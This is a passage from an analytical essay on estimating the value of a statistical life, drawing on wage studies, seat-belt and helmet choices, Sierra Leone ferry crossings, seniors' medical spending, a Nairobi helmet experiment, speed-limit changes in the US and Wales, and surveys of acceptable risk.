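| Mrozek and Taylor (2002) | 91 estimates from US wage studies, adjusted to recommended methods | $3.7 million or $6.5 million, depending on the source of risk data |
| Viscusi and Aldy (2003) | 45 US estimates, with the original methods | $9.1 million |
| Kochi, Hubbell and Kramer (2006) | 45 wage studies and surveys from high-income countries, without negative estimates | $8.0 million |
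| Robinson and Hammitt (2016) | Six wage studies and three surveys | $8.9 million |
| Viscusi (2018) | 818 estimates from 42 US studies, corrected for selective publication | $3.9 million to $12.3 million, depending on the model |

Banzhaf then combined these five reviews. He gave Viscusi's 2018 review double weight because it is the most recent, put the negative estimates back into Kochi, Hubbell and Kramer's average, and raised all the figures to account for income growth. This gives a mean VSL of $8.0 million, with a 90% interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million. Without the income adjustment, the mean is $7.1 million. If he instead adds two reviews by US government agencies and weights all seven equally, the mean is $8.9 million.

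The wide interval reflects disagreement between the reviews as well as the uncertainty within each. Banzhaf acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgement. Combining reviews can't remove an error they share. If most wage studies count extra pay for injury risk or unpleasant conditions as pay for fatal risk, the average will be too high however many studies it includes.

OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* draws on different evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, pooled studies from around the world, including surveys and studies of purchases as well as wages. It included only studies published between 2009 and 2024, arguing that methods have improved and that recent choices are a better guide to future ones. It also initially adjusted the data less, removing extreme outliers and then taking plain averages. It advises against using these averages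 without further adjustment for things like income.

VSL estimates can depend heavily on when the studies were done. The OECD cites a survey in China that produced a VSL 25 times higher when researchers repeated it after 11 years. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) argue in *Revisiting EPA's VSL* that there is now enough recent research to replace the US EPA's baseline figure, which relies on studies from 1974 to 1991. A pooled VSL is therefore best read as an average for the particular populations and years studied.

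### What workers know and what else they could do

None of these averages shows that most workers knew about the danger. If a few well-informed applicants turn down a dangerous job, the employer may have to raise the pay for everyone who takes it, including people who have never thought about the risk. Researchers who study wages rarely check whether workers knew the risk. Mrozek and Taylor recommend using objective risk data in place of workers' own reports, which is sensible for measuring danger but leaves out the evidence that would show whether workers knowingly accepted it.

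The premium also seems to vary with the kind of danger. *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk* reports that full-time workers in 2020 and 2021 earned $24 a week more in jobs where the risk of dying from COVID-19 was 1 in 1,000 higher. If that is a yearly risk, the premium is about $1,250 a year and the VSL is only about $1.2 million. Workers may have underestimated a new danger, or pay may not have had time to adjust. The data on deaths also came from death certificates, which don't establish whether people caught the virus at work. Lee and Taylor cite research on a more familiar risk, which found no extra pay for the danger of road accidents among people who drive for a living.

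Some critics doubt that workers earn a premium for dangerous jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* calls wage compensation for hazardous work a myth, and notes that US workplace death rates are higher than the European Union's by 20% in construction, 50% in manufacturing and 100% in transport and storage. This gap suggests that the danger of a job depends on more than workers' tastes, but it doesn't show that workers aren't paid for the danger. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticises a newspaper article for repeating the claim that workers demand higher wages for risk.

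Workers with few employers to choose from may still be paid extra for dangerous work. In US labour markets where a few employers dominate hiring, wages are lower overall, but the extra pay for each unit of fatal risk is higher. A worker can receive this extra pay and still have no safer job to go to.

Wages therefore support the behaviour claim on average, because many people work in more dangerous jobs that pay somewhat more for the danger. They support the attitude claim only for workers who understood the risk and had a reasonable alternative. A soldier who has been to Iraq, knows his occupation's death rate and re-enlists when he could go home probably meets both conditions. A warehouse worker who took the only job in town in 2020 may meet neither, even if her pay included something for the risk.

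## Evidence from purchases, protective habits and travel

Wages show only how workers trade money for safety at work. Everyone else also makes choices about danger when they buy cars, fasten seat belts, pay for medical treatment or decide how to travel, and economists have used all of these choices to estimate the VSL. Most of these estimates measure willingness to pay, in money, time or comfort.

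The simplest case is a product whose only significant cost is money. Suppose a smoke alarm costs $5 a year and lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by two micromorts (both figures are invented). Someone who knows this and buys the alarm for her own protection has a VSL of at least $2.5 million, and someone who knows it and doesn't buy has a lower one. Car purchases can give a more precise figure because buyers choose among many models, but the extra price of a safer car also pays for protecting passengers and preventing nonfatal injuries.

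### Pricing a seat belt

Using a fitted seat belt is free, but it takes time and can be uncomfortable. In 1979 the economist Glenn Blomquist put a monetary value on that time and discomfort to estimate the cost of wearing one. Andersson (2012), in *Consistency in preferences for road safety*, applied this method to rear seat belts, using a 1998 postal survey of Swedish adults.

The calculation assumes that belts take 1.67 hours a year to use, or about 16 seconds a day. Andersson valued that time at 60% of the average after-tax wage, which makes it worth only $9 a year. Discomfort adds another $347, a figure borrowed from earlier seat-belt research. In return, the belt removes a yearly risk equivalent to 116 micromorts. This includes injuries, converted into fractions of a death. (A 50-year-old Swede's whole risk of dying on the road was about 50 micromorts a year, so injuries must make up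 more than half of the 116.)

Dividing $356 by 0.000116 gives a threshold of about $3.1 million. On these assumptions, only passengers with a VSL above that threshold will wear the belt. Because 82% of respondents said they always wore it, the average passenger's VSL must be somewhat above the threshold, and a statistical adjustment for this raises the estimate to $3.4 million.

Almost all of that figure comes from the discomfort. Counting only the time, the threshold would be $79,000. Rear belts were also compulsory in Sweden, with a fine of about $100 for not wearing one. Andersson left the fine out, assuming that few people would be caught, but some passengers may have buckled up simply because the law required it.

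### The same people on bicycles

Only 10% of the same respondents always wore a bicycle helmet, which adults were free to leave at home. Andersson's method gives a VSL of $24 million for helmets, seven times the figure for belts:

| | Rear seat belt | Bicycle helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Time, per year | $9 | $9 |
| Discomfort, per year | $347 | $347 |
| Adjustment for how many people use it | +$38 | −$57 |
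| Total | $395 | $300 |
| Risk removed per year, in micromorts | 116 | 12.6 |
| Implied VSL | $3.4 million | $24 million |

Helmets imply a higher VSL than seat belts, even though most people refuse to wear them, because Andersson had no data on the time and discomfort of wearing a helmet and used the seat-belt figures instead. Dividing a similar cost by a risk reduction nine times smaller gives a much larger VSL. The two estimates would agree if a year of helmet discomfort were valued at $90 instead of $347. Andersson also thinks the gap comes from the model's assumptions and not from people's preferences, and has more confidence in the seat-belt figure.

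The choices are easy to reconcile even with the borrowed costs. Before the adjustment, the helmet is worth wearing only for someone with a VSL above $28 million. Someone with a VSL of $10 million should therefore wear the belt but not the helmet, as 64% of the respondents did. Of the 73 people who always wore a helmet, 71 also always wore the belt, as the model would predict.

Other results fit less well with a deliberate trade-off. People who always wore a seat belt rated their risk of dying on the road slightly higher than people who never wore one did, but the difference could easily be chance. Helmet use had no clear relation to perceived risk, though the survey asked about road risk in general and may have missed what people thought about cycling. Respondents who said they would pay nothing for a safety device wore belts about as often as those who offered the most. Andersson notes that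 an earlier American comparison found that people's belt use matched what they said they would pay, while a Swedish one found that it did not.

### Crossing to Freetown

Travellers to Sierra Leone face a much starker choice. The international airport is across an estuary from the capital, Freetown, and there is no bridge. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, interviewed 561 travellers in 2012 and recorded 1,793 of their crossings, including some from earlier years. The options differed greatly in price, speed and danger:

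| Crossing | Price | Time | Micromorts per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2, or $5 in the VIP section | 100 minutes, including a bus | 44 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 26 |
| Hovercraft | $35 to $60 | 40 minutes | 39 |
| Helicopter | The most expensive | 12 minutes | 184 |

At the US rate of 1.1 micromorts per 100 miles, one helicopter flight was as dangerous as driving about 16,700 miles.

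The water taxi cost $38 more than the ferry, saved 55 minutes and avoided 19 micromorts. For someone who values an hour at $20, the saved time is worth about $18, so the extra safety costs her about $20. If she still takes the ferry, and nothing else matters to her, her VSL is below about $1 million. Anyone who values an hour at more than about $41 should take the water taxi, because the saved time alone is worth more than the extra fare. The average non-African in the sample earned $47.60 an hour.

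León and Miguel combined all the choices in a statistical model that also accounted for how each traveller rated the crossings on qualities such as comfort, noise and crowding. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others. Without the ratings, the African estimate fell to $295,000, so that estimate depends a good deal on how well the ratings captured what people liked about each crossing.

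These estimates assume that travellers knew the risks. While 63% correctly ranked the helicopter as the most dangerous option, 60% thought the ferry was the safest, and only 7% thought it was the water taxi, which had the best record. Among ferry passengers, 84% gave safety as a reason for their choice. In the model, these passengers accept extra danger to save money, but most of them thought they were avoiding it.

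They may have been right, because the water taxi's rate comes from a single accident since the service began in December 2008, and one more like it would have made the water taxi look more dangerous than the ferry. León and Miguel tested whether poor information explained their results by comparing Sierra Leoneans with other Africans and by leaving out first-time visitors. The estimates barely changed, which suggests that differences in local knowledge don't explain the results, but these tests can't detect a mistake that locals and visitors share.

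### Medical spending after 65

Older people are nearly absent from wage studies, though they gain most from policies such as reducing air pollution. *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024) studied this group using records of 22,206 retired Americans aged 67 and over. Their medical care cost an average of $16,544 a year, of which they paid $2,617 themselves.

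For example, if an extra $10,000 of care raises a patient's chance of surviving by 1 in 1,000, the care costs $10 million for each death prevented. If the patient pays a quarter of the bill, her own cost is $2.5 million per death prevented, and that is her VSL if she chose how much care to buy with this trade-off in mind.

It is hard to measure how much medical spending improves survival, because sicker people spend more and also die sooner. Doctors treat patients more intensively in some regions than in others, so Ketcham and colleagues measured how spending changed when people moved between regions. They then used these regional differences to estimate the effect of spending on survival.

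The average VSL was just under $1 million at age 67 and fell almost steadily with age. Among 67-year-olds, it was nearly $2 million for those in excellent health and $0.6 million for those in good health. The estimates are imprecise, but even the upper limit for people in their late sixties, about $5 million, is well below the $10 million to $15 million that Ketcham and colleagues give as the usual range from wage studies. Part of the gap exists because older people have fewer years left. When Ketcham and colleagues converted their results into a value per year of life, the uncertainty range included the values that wage studies imply.

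It is less clear that patients knew how much their care improved their chance of survival. A doctor can explain the risks of a treatment, which is more help than a driver or a ferry passenger gets. Ketcham and colleagues also found that having help with decisions, or knowing little about the health-care system, changed the estimates by less than 10% on average. But a patient who understands how Medicare, the public insurance programme, works may still not know how much another $1,000 of care improves the chance of surviving the year, which even researchers with millions of records find hard to estimate.

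### An experiment that changed beliefs

The best way to deal with mistaken beliefs is to measure them. *A New Experimental Method for Estimating Demand for Non-market Goods* (Killeen, 2025) measured the beliefs of motorcycle-taxi passengers in Nairobi, who rarely wear helmets. Surveyors randomly assigned passengers to three groups. The first group received an estimate of their own risk and research showing that helmets prevent 42% of deaths. The second received the same risk estimate but a figure of 70% from a different study, and the control group received no information. Surveyors asked all three groups how likely a helmet was to save their lives over the five years it would last.

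Passengers then named the smallest cash payment they would prefer to a free helmet. The surveyor revealed a random amount. If it was at least as much as the passenger had asked for, she got the cash; otherwise, she got the helmet. Answering honestly was generally in the passenger's interest, because her answer determined which prize she got but not how much cash was on offer.

Most passengers had overestimated how well helmets work. Hearing the 42% figure lowered passengers' average estimate of the chance that a helmet would save their life from 2.22% to 1.41%, and lowered the value they placed on the helmet by about $3. Dividing $3 by that drop in perceived chance (0.0081) gives a VSL of roughly $370. Killeen's preferred estimate, which also uses differences in how dangerous people thought motorcycles were, is $224, or about 5% of a year's income, with a 95% range of $34 to $429. These dollars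 are adjusted for Kenyan prices.

A more common method divides what each person would give up for the helmet by a statistical estimate of the risk it removes, and gives an average VSL of over $380,000 from the same data. Suppose a passenger values a helmet at $20 and faces a 1 in 4,000 risk of death over five years, which was about the median. A helmet that prevents 42% of deaths then has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of saving her life, so her VSL is $190,000. If she instead believes the chance is 2.22%, her VSL is at most $900, and probably much lower, because many passengers wanted a helmet mainly to avoid injuries, hospital bills and lost wages.

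Passengers' beliefs were almost unrelated to their estimated risk. People who rode more often didn't think they were in more danger, but people who knew an accident victim did. Passengers reported about twice as much long-term risk if it had rained on the day of the survey.

The $224 estimate assumes that passengers acted on roughly the risks they reported. Their mean estimate of the five-year risk of death without a helmet was 3.4%, but the median was 0.1%, so a minority gave very high numbers. Killeen got similar results after limiting the extreme answers or leaving out any one of the three groups. Asking about deaths among 10,000 riders, instead of the passenger's own chance of dying, gave a VSL of $151. But Killeen acknowledges that comparing the groups would not reveal whether they all exaggerated the risk by the same proportion. If passengers acted on a tenth of the risk they reported,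 their VSL would be about $2,240, which is still less than half of the median income.

Killeen points to other evidence that a value this low is possible. In one Kenyan study, only 40% of pregnant women bought a mosquito net at $0.60, which works out at about $110 per death prevented. People with very little money have other urgent uses for it. Killeen therefore warns against using the result to cut foreign-funded health programmes, since the people these programmes help don't give up any of their own spending.

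### Why the estimates disagree

Differences between people explain some of the variation. Richer and less fatalistic travellers in Sierra Leone tended to have higher VSLs, and income and fatalism together accounted for about a third of the gap between Africans and non-Africans. Killeen argues that income could also explain the gap between Nairobi and Sierra Leone, where travellers earned about 16 times as much. But that would require VSL to rise almost three times as fast as income in percentage terms. Within the Nairobi sample, it rose only 1.14 times as fast. At that rate, 16 times the income would raise a VSL of $224 to about $5,000, not to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Differences between people also can't explain the Swedish result, which came from a single group.

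Misjudged risk better explains the Nairobi VSL, which fell enormously when people's own beliefs about the risks replaced the official figures. It may also distort the Sierra Leone estimates, though it is hard to say by how much.

In Sweden, the discomfort figure is the most likely source of the problem. Habit may also matter. A passenger who fastens her belt without thinking isn't weighing costs and benefits on that trip, which would help explain why people who said they would pay nothing for safety still wore belts. But Andersson's survey can't separate habit from obedience to the law.

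There is less evidence that people's preferences are unstable. If they were, estimates should shift with the method or with recent events. Killeen's estimates stayed in the hundreds of dollars across several ways of measuring beliefs, though the margins of error were wide. León and Miguel's estimates hardly changed when they left out trips made within two months of an accident. The rain in Nairobi changed what people believed about the danger, which is different from changing how much they minded it.

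### Which choices look informed

Flying to Freetown by helicopter is the clearest case of knowingly accepting a risk. The crashes were notorious, most travellers knew the helicopter was the most dangerous option, and there were usually other ways across. The helicopter was 33 minutes faster than the water taxi but added about 159 micromorts. Someone who valued an hour at $50 and knew these figures would need a VSL below about $175,000 to fly, even if the tickets had cost the same. Only 2% of the recorded trips were by helicopter, partly because it wasn't always running.

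Choosing a medical treatment can be an informed trade-off when a doctor has explained what it is likely to achieve. Wearing a seat belt is sensible, but it is weak evidence of a trade-off when the law requires it and the size of its main drawback is a guess. People who took the ferry were usually trying to be safe.

Riding without a helmet in Nairobi is the weakest evidence that people accept a risk. A survey that Killeen cites found that 3% of passengers wore one, and Transaid's *Helmets testing and awareness needed to curb Kenyan motorcycle deaths* puts the figure at 15%. Many passengers didn't know they could buy a helmet without owning a motorcycle. Price is another obstacle. A certified helmet that leaves an Asian factory at $23 costs a rider in Nairobi $93 (World Economic Forum, 2026). The passengers in Killeen's study, who could have a helmet for free, often valued it at more than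 the manufacturer's price of 580 shillings, about 15% of a week's median wages.

The person who drives to save an hour has better alternatives than the Nairobi passenger but probably doesn't know much more about the danger, and nothing about the trip prompts her to think about it.

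## Evidence from speed limits and helmet laws

People can choose whether to drive, but a legislature sets the speed limit for everybody, including people who would prefer slower traffic and people who live beside the road. Economists have still used speed limits to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL), partly because legislators can look up the likely deaths before they vote. Ashenfelter wants policy to follow preferences near the middle of the public's range. He thinks political decisions are in principle the best evidence of those preferences, though such decisions may not reflect them or may rest on poor information.

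### The 65 mph limit

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. Every state had previously allowed faster daytime driving. Deaths per mile fell by 15% immediately afterwards, and people noticed the drop. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstate highways. Of the 47 states that had such roads, 40 raised the limit and seven kept it at 55.

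Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared 21 of the states that raised the limit with the seven that didn't, using data from 1982 to 1993. They also compared rural interstates with urban interstates and rural main roads in the same states, where the limit generally stayed at 55. This second comparison would remove the effect of anything that changed the number of deaths on all of a state's roads, such as a bad winter or a recession.

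The higher limit raised average speeds by 2.5 mph, or about 4%, and death rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death, which is 14 years of continuous time. The average wage in these states was $12.33 an hour, so the time saved per death was worth:

125,000 × $12.33 ≈ $1.54 million

This estimate is in 1997 dollars. In 2019 dollars it is about $2.5 million, less than a third of the $8.0 million that Banzhaf estimated by combining reviews that rely mostly on wages.

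Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the $1.54 million as an upper bound on the VSL in the states that raised their limits. It is only an upper bound because a state that put no value on preventing deaths would also have raised its limit, just as a driver who put no value on safety would also take the car to save an hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also modelled the states' decisions to estimate the VSL itself, but the results were too imprecise to be much use.

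The bound is uncertain too. When Ashenfelter compared only rural interstates, he got $1.6 million by analysing proportional changes in travel time and deaths, and $5.9 million by analysing absolute changes. Estimates for single states varied even more, from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin in Ashenfelter and Greenstone's companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), though chance alone could explain that spread. The weighted average was $1.14 million. Only three states gave statistically significant results, and their average was $2.31 million. If journals had published only those three, the published average would have been twice as high, and the same kind of selective publication inflates averages of wage studies.

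Researchers also disputed how many people the new limit killed. Lave and Elias argued for counting deaths statewide, because police freed from enforcing 55 mph on rural interstates could work on more dangerous roads. If they were right, fewer deaths elsewhere offset some of the extra deaths on the interstates, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone's method would overstate the harm because it treats those other roads as unaffected. Ashenfelter's figures show that death rates on urban interstates fell about 6% more in the states that raised their limits, with almost no difference on rural main roads. That is small next to 35%, but rural interstates carry only part of a state's traffic, so small improvements elsewhere could matter. A lower death toll would mean more hours saved per death and a higher upper bound.

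The argument resumed when Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995. Safety groups predicted 6,400 more deaths. The Cato Institute's *Speed Doesn't Kill* reports that the death rate instead fell to a record low in 1997. But the rate had been falling for decades, so a record low doesn't show that faster traffic caused no extra deaths.

### Costs to people who aren't driving

Ashenfelter also favours speed limits as evidence because, he says, the people who save time are the ones who bear the risk. But *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) found that higher limits also impose large costs on other people. Van Benthem studied the 1987 and 1996 speed limit increases in California, Oregon and Washington. He compared the affected highways with similar ones in the same state, and compared air quality and births near the affected highways with those further away.

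Raising the limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. Carbon monoxide near the roads rose by 14% to 24%. The risk of fetal death in the last three months of pregnancy rose by about 9%, though van Benthem found no significant effect on infant deaths, low birth weight or premature birth.

He then calculated how low the VSL would have to be for the 1987 increases to be worthwhile:

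| Costs counted | Highest VSL that justifies going faster (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| The driver's own costs | $6.0 million |
| All deaths in crashes | $5.1 million |
| The above, plus nonfatal crashes, fuel, climate damage and harm to fetuses and infants | $2.0 million |
| The above, plus the effects of pollution on adults | $0.9 million |

A driver with a VSL of $4 million would gain from the higher limit, but a government that applied the same value to everyone affected, and counted other effects as well as crash deaths, should have kept the old limit.

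The last row is the least certain, because van Benthem took the effects on adults from other research. He also values a late fetal death as highly as any other death, which many people would dispute. The private result depends on how time is valued. Van Benthem uses the full after-tax wage, but under the US Department of Transportation's guidelines, which value personal travel time at 60% of the wage, the driver's threshold falls from $6.0 million to $2.4 million. The social threshold falls almost to zero, so the finding that society lost from the change is more robust than the finding that drivers gained.

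Van Benthem suggests that governments may have raised limits in response to drivers, or because they didn't know how much harm higher limits would do. Official documents hardly mentioned pollution or nonfatal crashes, and much of the research linking exhaust to deaths didn't exist in 1987. Legislators may have knowingly accepted more deaths from crashes, but they could hardly have known about the deaths from pollution.

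### Wales and the 20 mph limit

Wales, by contrast, lowered the default limit from 30 mph to 20 mph on 17 September 2023 on streets with regular lighting, which are mostly residential or busy with pedestrians. The share of roads with a 20 mph limit rose from 2% to 37%, according to *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) by Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service.

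The official forecast for the Welsh 20mph limit was a net benefit of £1.87 billion over 30 years if journey time was left out, and a net loss of £4.48 billion if it was included. *Will the 20mph limits slow down the Welsh economy*, by 20's Plenty for Us, a group that campaigns for the lower limit, reports both figures. Yet the Welsh Government said most journeys would take only around one minute longer. It also expected the limit to save nine lives and prevent 98 serious injuries a year, according to the motoring article *New 20mph limits*.

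The minister responsible, Julie James, nevertheless declared in the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) that the benefits justified the likely costs. The Senedd, the Welsh parliament, approved the change by 39 votes to 15.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone's reasoning also works in reverse. A government that accepts a large loss of time to prevent a death reveals a lower bound on its VSL. Preventing nine deaths a year for 30 years makes 270 deaths prevented, and £4.48 billion divided by 270 is about £16.6 million per death, on top of whatever value the forecast already gave to each one. This estimate is crude because it ignores the timing of the deaths and attributes the whole loss to preventing them, although ministers also wanted fewer injuries and more walking. It also assumes that ministers believed the forecast, but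 the government said the method might not reflect the true cost. Someone who thinks losing a minute hardly matters can support a 20 mph limit without putting an unusually high value on preventing deaths.

Casualties have fallen since most 30 mph roads in Wales became 20 mph roads. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* compares April to June 2026 with the same months of 2023. It combines 20 mph and 30 mph roads because so many moved from one group to the other. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) gives counts showing that collisions fell by 37%, from 477 to 299, and casualties by 35%, from 584 to 378. A single quarter can be misleading, and the annual figures show a smaller improvement. The Welsh Government recorded 1,469 collisions on these roads in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022 but 2% more than in 2024.

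The best evidence that the limit caused much of the fall comes from comparing Wales with its neighbours. Senedd Research compared four-quarter averages for the second quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. Collisions on 20 mph and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5% in Wales and 4.7% in England, and rose by 1.5% in Scotland. On other Welsh roads they hardly changed. The UK's statistics regulator, the OSR, recommends comparing three years of data from before and after the change, and advises scepticism towards confident claims about what caused the fall. There are no official figures for traffic on roads with different limits, so some of the fall could be due to people driving less or using other roads. The government's final evaluation is due in 2029.

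It is too early to say how many deaths the limit has prevented. On all Welsh roads, 96 people died in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. With numbers this small, a true reduction of nine deaths a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Protesters marched against Wales's default 20 mph limit, vandals damaged signs, and nearly half a million people signed a petition, a Senedd record, according to Nation.Cymru's *1000 fewer casualties in Wales after 2 years of 20mph* (2025). Councils have since returned some roads to 30 mph. Anglesey approved 22 of the 25 such proposals it considered. But the default remains, and in autumn 2026 the Senedd voted 51 to 37 against a motion to scrap it, as Bro Radio's *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* reports. In that debate, the Green politician Paul Rock asked "whose freedom do we value", and contrasted a car journey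 less than a minute quicker with a child's ability to walk safely to school.

### Motorcycle helmets and the freedom to take risks

Helmet laws raise the question of freedom more directly than speed limits do, because most of the risk falls on the rider who chooses it. In the late 1960s the US government began withholding some highway money from states without a helmet law, and by 1975 all but three states required every motorcyclist to wear one. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and within a few years about half the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

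Deaths generally rose after such changes. In 2000, Florida exempted riders aged 21 and over from its helmet law if they had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. NHTSA counted 515 motorcyclist deaths in the state from 1997 to 1999 and 933 from 2001 to 2003, an increase of 81%. Motorcycling was also becoming more popular, so the repeal didn't cause the whole increase. Deaths rose even among riders under 21, who still had to wear helmets, perhaps because police found the law harder to enforce once most riders were exempt. *Motorcycle helmets and traffic safety* (Dee 2009) compares states over time and estimates that laws covering all riders reduce motorcyclist deaths by 27%.

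Michigan exempted most riders aged 21 and over from its helmet law in 2012. Patrick Carter and colleagues (2017) found that helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 93% to 71% over the next 12 months, while the share who died stayed at about 3%. Head injuries among riders taken to trauma centres became more common. If helmets prevent 42% of deaths, the figure Killeen gave passengers in Nairobi, the fall in helmet use should have raised deaths per crash by about 15%. A single year of data from one state could easily miss an increase of that size.

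Many opponents of helmet laws accept that helmets save lives. They argue that adults may take risks with their own lives, a view that descends from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others but not for his own good. Paternalistic laws break this rule. On this view, a rider doesn't need to show that the pleasure of riding without a helmet is worth the added risk, because the decision is hers even if she makes it badly.

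One reply is that other people pay when a rider crashes. A federal court in Massachusetts upheld a helmet law in 1972 partly because the public may have to pay for an injured rider's treatment and support her family. Florida's insurance requirement was meant to meet this objection, though a serious head injury can cost far more than the required $10,000 in coverage. But riding with a helmet is still much more dangerous than driving a car, so the same costs would also justify banning motorcycles, and probably mountaineering. A Michigan appeals court struck down that state's helmet law in 1968 out of a similar worry about what else such reasoning could justify.

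Riders who would welcome a helmet law are a harder case for Mill's defenders. Schelling noticed in the 1970s that ice hockey players went without helmets even though some said they would happily wear one if the league made everybody do it. Each player feared looking timid or losing a small advantage. Playing without helmets suggested that they accepted the danger, yet they might have voted for a rule requiring helmets. Some motorcyclists may be in the same position, but the organised campaigns to repeal helmet laws show that many are not.

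A helmet repeal is weak evidence about the VSL, because a legislator may think that every rider who goes without a helmet is making a terrible mistake and still vote to allow it. This argument from liberty supports allowing some preventable deaths, but it can't justify a higher speed limit on a road that other people have to cross.

### Whose preference a law reveals

Ashenfelter and Greenstone infer the public's VSL from a speed limit by assuming that legislators knew the trade-off and acted on behalf of a driver with roughly median preferences. The first assumption is fairly safe for crash deaths, because a widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report had explained how higher limits affect speeds and deaths, and the fall in deaths after 1974 was well known.

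For the second assumption, they point out that no state in their study went back to 55 mph. This is weaker evidence, because governments often leave an unpopular rule alone. The changes after 1995 are stronger evidence. By the end of 1997, only three states still had a 55 mph limit on rural interstates, and 27 had gone above 65. Inertia can't explain a change that so many states deliberately made. Most drivers in those states probably wanted to go faster, though they may have had no idea of the number of deaths.

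In Wales, public support for the 20 mph speed limit appeared to fall although the law stayed the same, which shows how hard it is to find a stable public preference behind a law. A representative survey in 2020 found broad support for the lower limit, according to *20mph limit in Wales has economic dis-benefits, analysis finds* (TransportXtra). The Labour politician Alun Davies campaigned for it in 2021 and remembers it as a relatively popular promise. In *20mph and all that* (Davies, 2026), he concedes that it is now widely disliked and says commentators routinely give it as one reason for Labour's election defeat in May 2026. Voters may have changed their minds once they had to drive at 20 mph, or the opponents may always have been there and become louder. Even if everyone who signed the petition lived in Wales, they would be only about 15% of the population.

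Laws may also reflect the preferences of legislators or the groups that lobby them. Ashenfelter cites examples collected by Viscusi in which US agencies' decisions, many of them environmental, implied VSLs far above the usual range. He suggests that environmental groups may have influenced these decisions in ways that concern about deaths alone wouldn't explain, and that this is especially likely when one group pays for another's safety. If the same electorate seems to value preventing a death at $1.5 million on the highway and at many times that from factory smoke, at least some of these decisions probably didn't reflect voters' preferences, though people might reasonably mind pollution more than car crashes.

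A law can pass even if most legislators didn't make the trade-off it seems to reflect. Suppose a third of legislators vote for 65 mph to save time, a third vote for it because they resent federal interference, and a third vote against it. The higher limit passes easily, although only a third of the legislators weighed time against deaths and chose time. Symbolic votes can instead overstate what people would give up for safety. Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a goal of no road deaths, but that doesn't show that Swedes would give up however much travel time it took to reach it.

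Old rules are even weaker evidence that people accept a known risk of death. Britain has had a 30 mph limit in towns since 1935, and most people who drive under it have never been asked whether it is worth the deaths. Before 2022, Wales's 30 mph limit showed mainly that nobody had changed it. The Senedd's vote to lower it that year was a considered choice, because members had forecasts of both the time lost and the lives saved. Moral arguments that start from society's acceptance of fast traffic, such as the philosopher Alastair Norcross's, can't assume that anyone made such a choice.

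## What people say about acceptable risk

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident statistics to find out how much danger the public accepts. He argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, a death rate that has lasted for decades shows how much risk people will tolerate. Starr estimated that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

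Starr added caveats that many of his readers ignored. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the results depended heavily on how Starr had handled them. He based his line for involuntary risks on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no estimate of the benefit of natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out, acceptable involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary activities, the power was 1.8. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 64 for involuntary activities and 3.5 for voluntary ones. The two lines also crossed, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk fits the data.

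Otway and Cohen objected to the figure of 1,000, but they still thought that people accept more risk when they have some control over it and could avoid it. They also pointed out that accident records show the actual level of risk but not how people perceived it. Starr put motor vehicles on his line for involuntary risks, which is odd because driving is the standard example of a risk that people choose.

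### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about acceptable risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the survey in *What makes risk acceptable?* and repeat it with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

Each participant considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary, new and controllable it was.

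The 1978 participants thought current risks were too high in about half of their judgements, acceptable in 40%, and lower than necessary in 10%. The risks they perceived had no clear relation to the benefits. But when Fischhoff and his colleagues adjusted each risk to the level participants would accept, activities with higher adjusted risks tended to be more beneficial. This gave Starr's general idea some support, though the correlations were modest, at 0.31 and 0.42.

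By 2013 that relationship had disappeared. Participants ranked the risks and benefits in much the same order as in 1978, but they called only 26% of the risks too high and 66% acceptable. Many of the activities had become safer in the meantime, and the original group was unusually liberal and environmentally minded, so the difference may not reflect a change in attitudes.

On average, the 2013 participants said driving would have to be five to eight times safer to be acceptable. The exact multiple deserves little weight, because the same people wanted skiing to be seven to 12 times safer and were content with the risk from handguns, even though they rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list. Still, they did not endorse the current death rate from driving, though they presumably travel by car most weeks.

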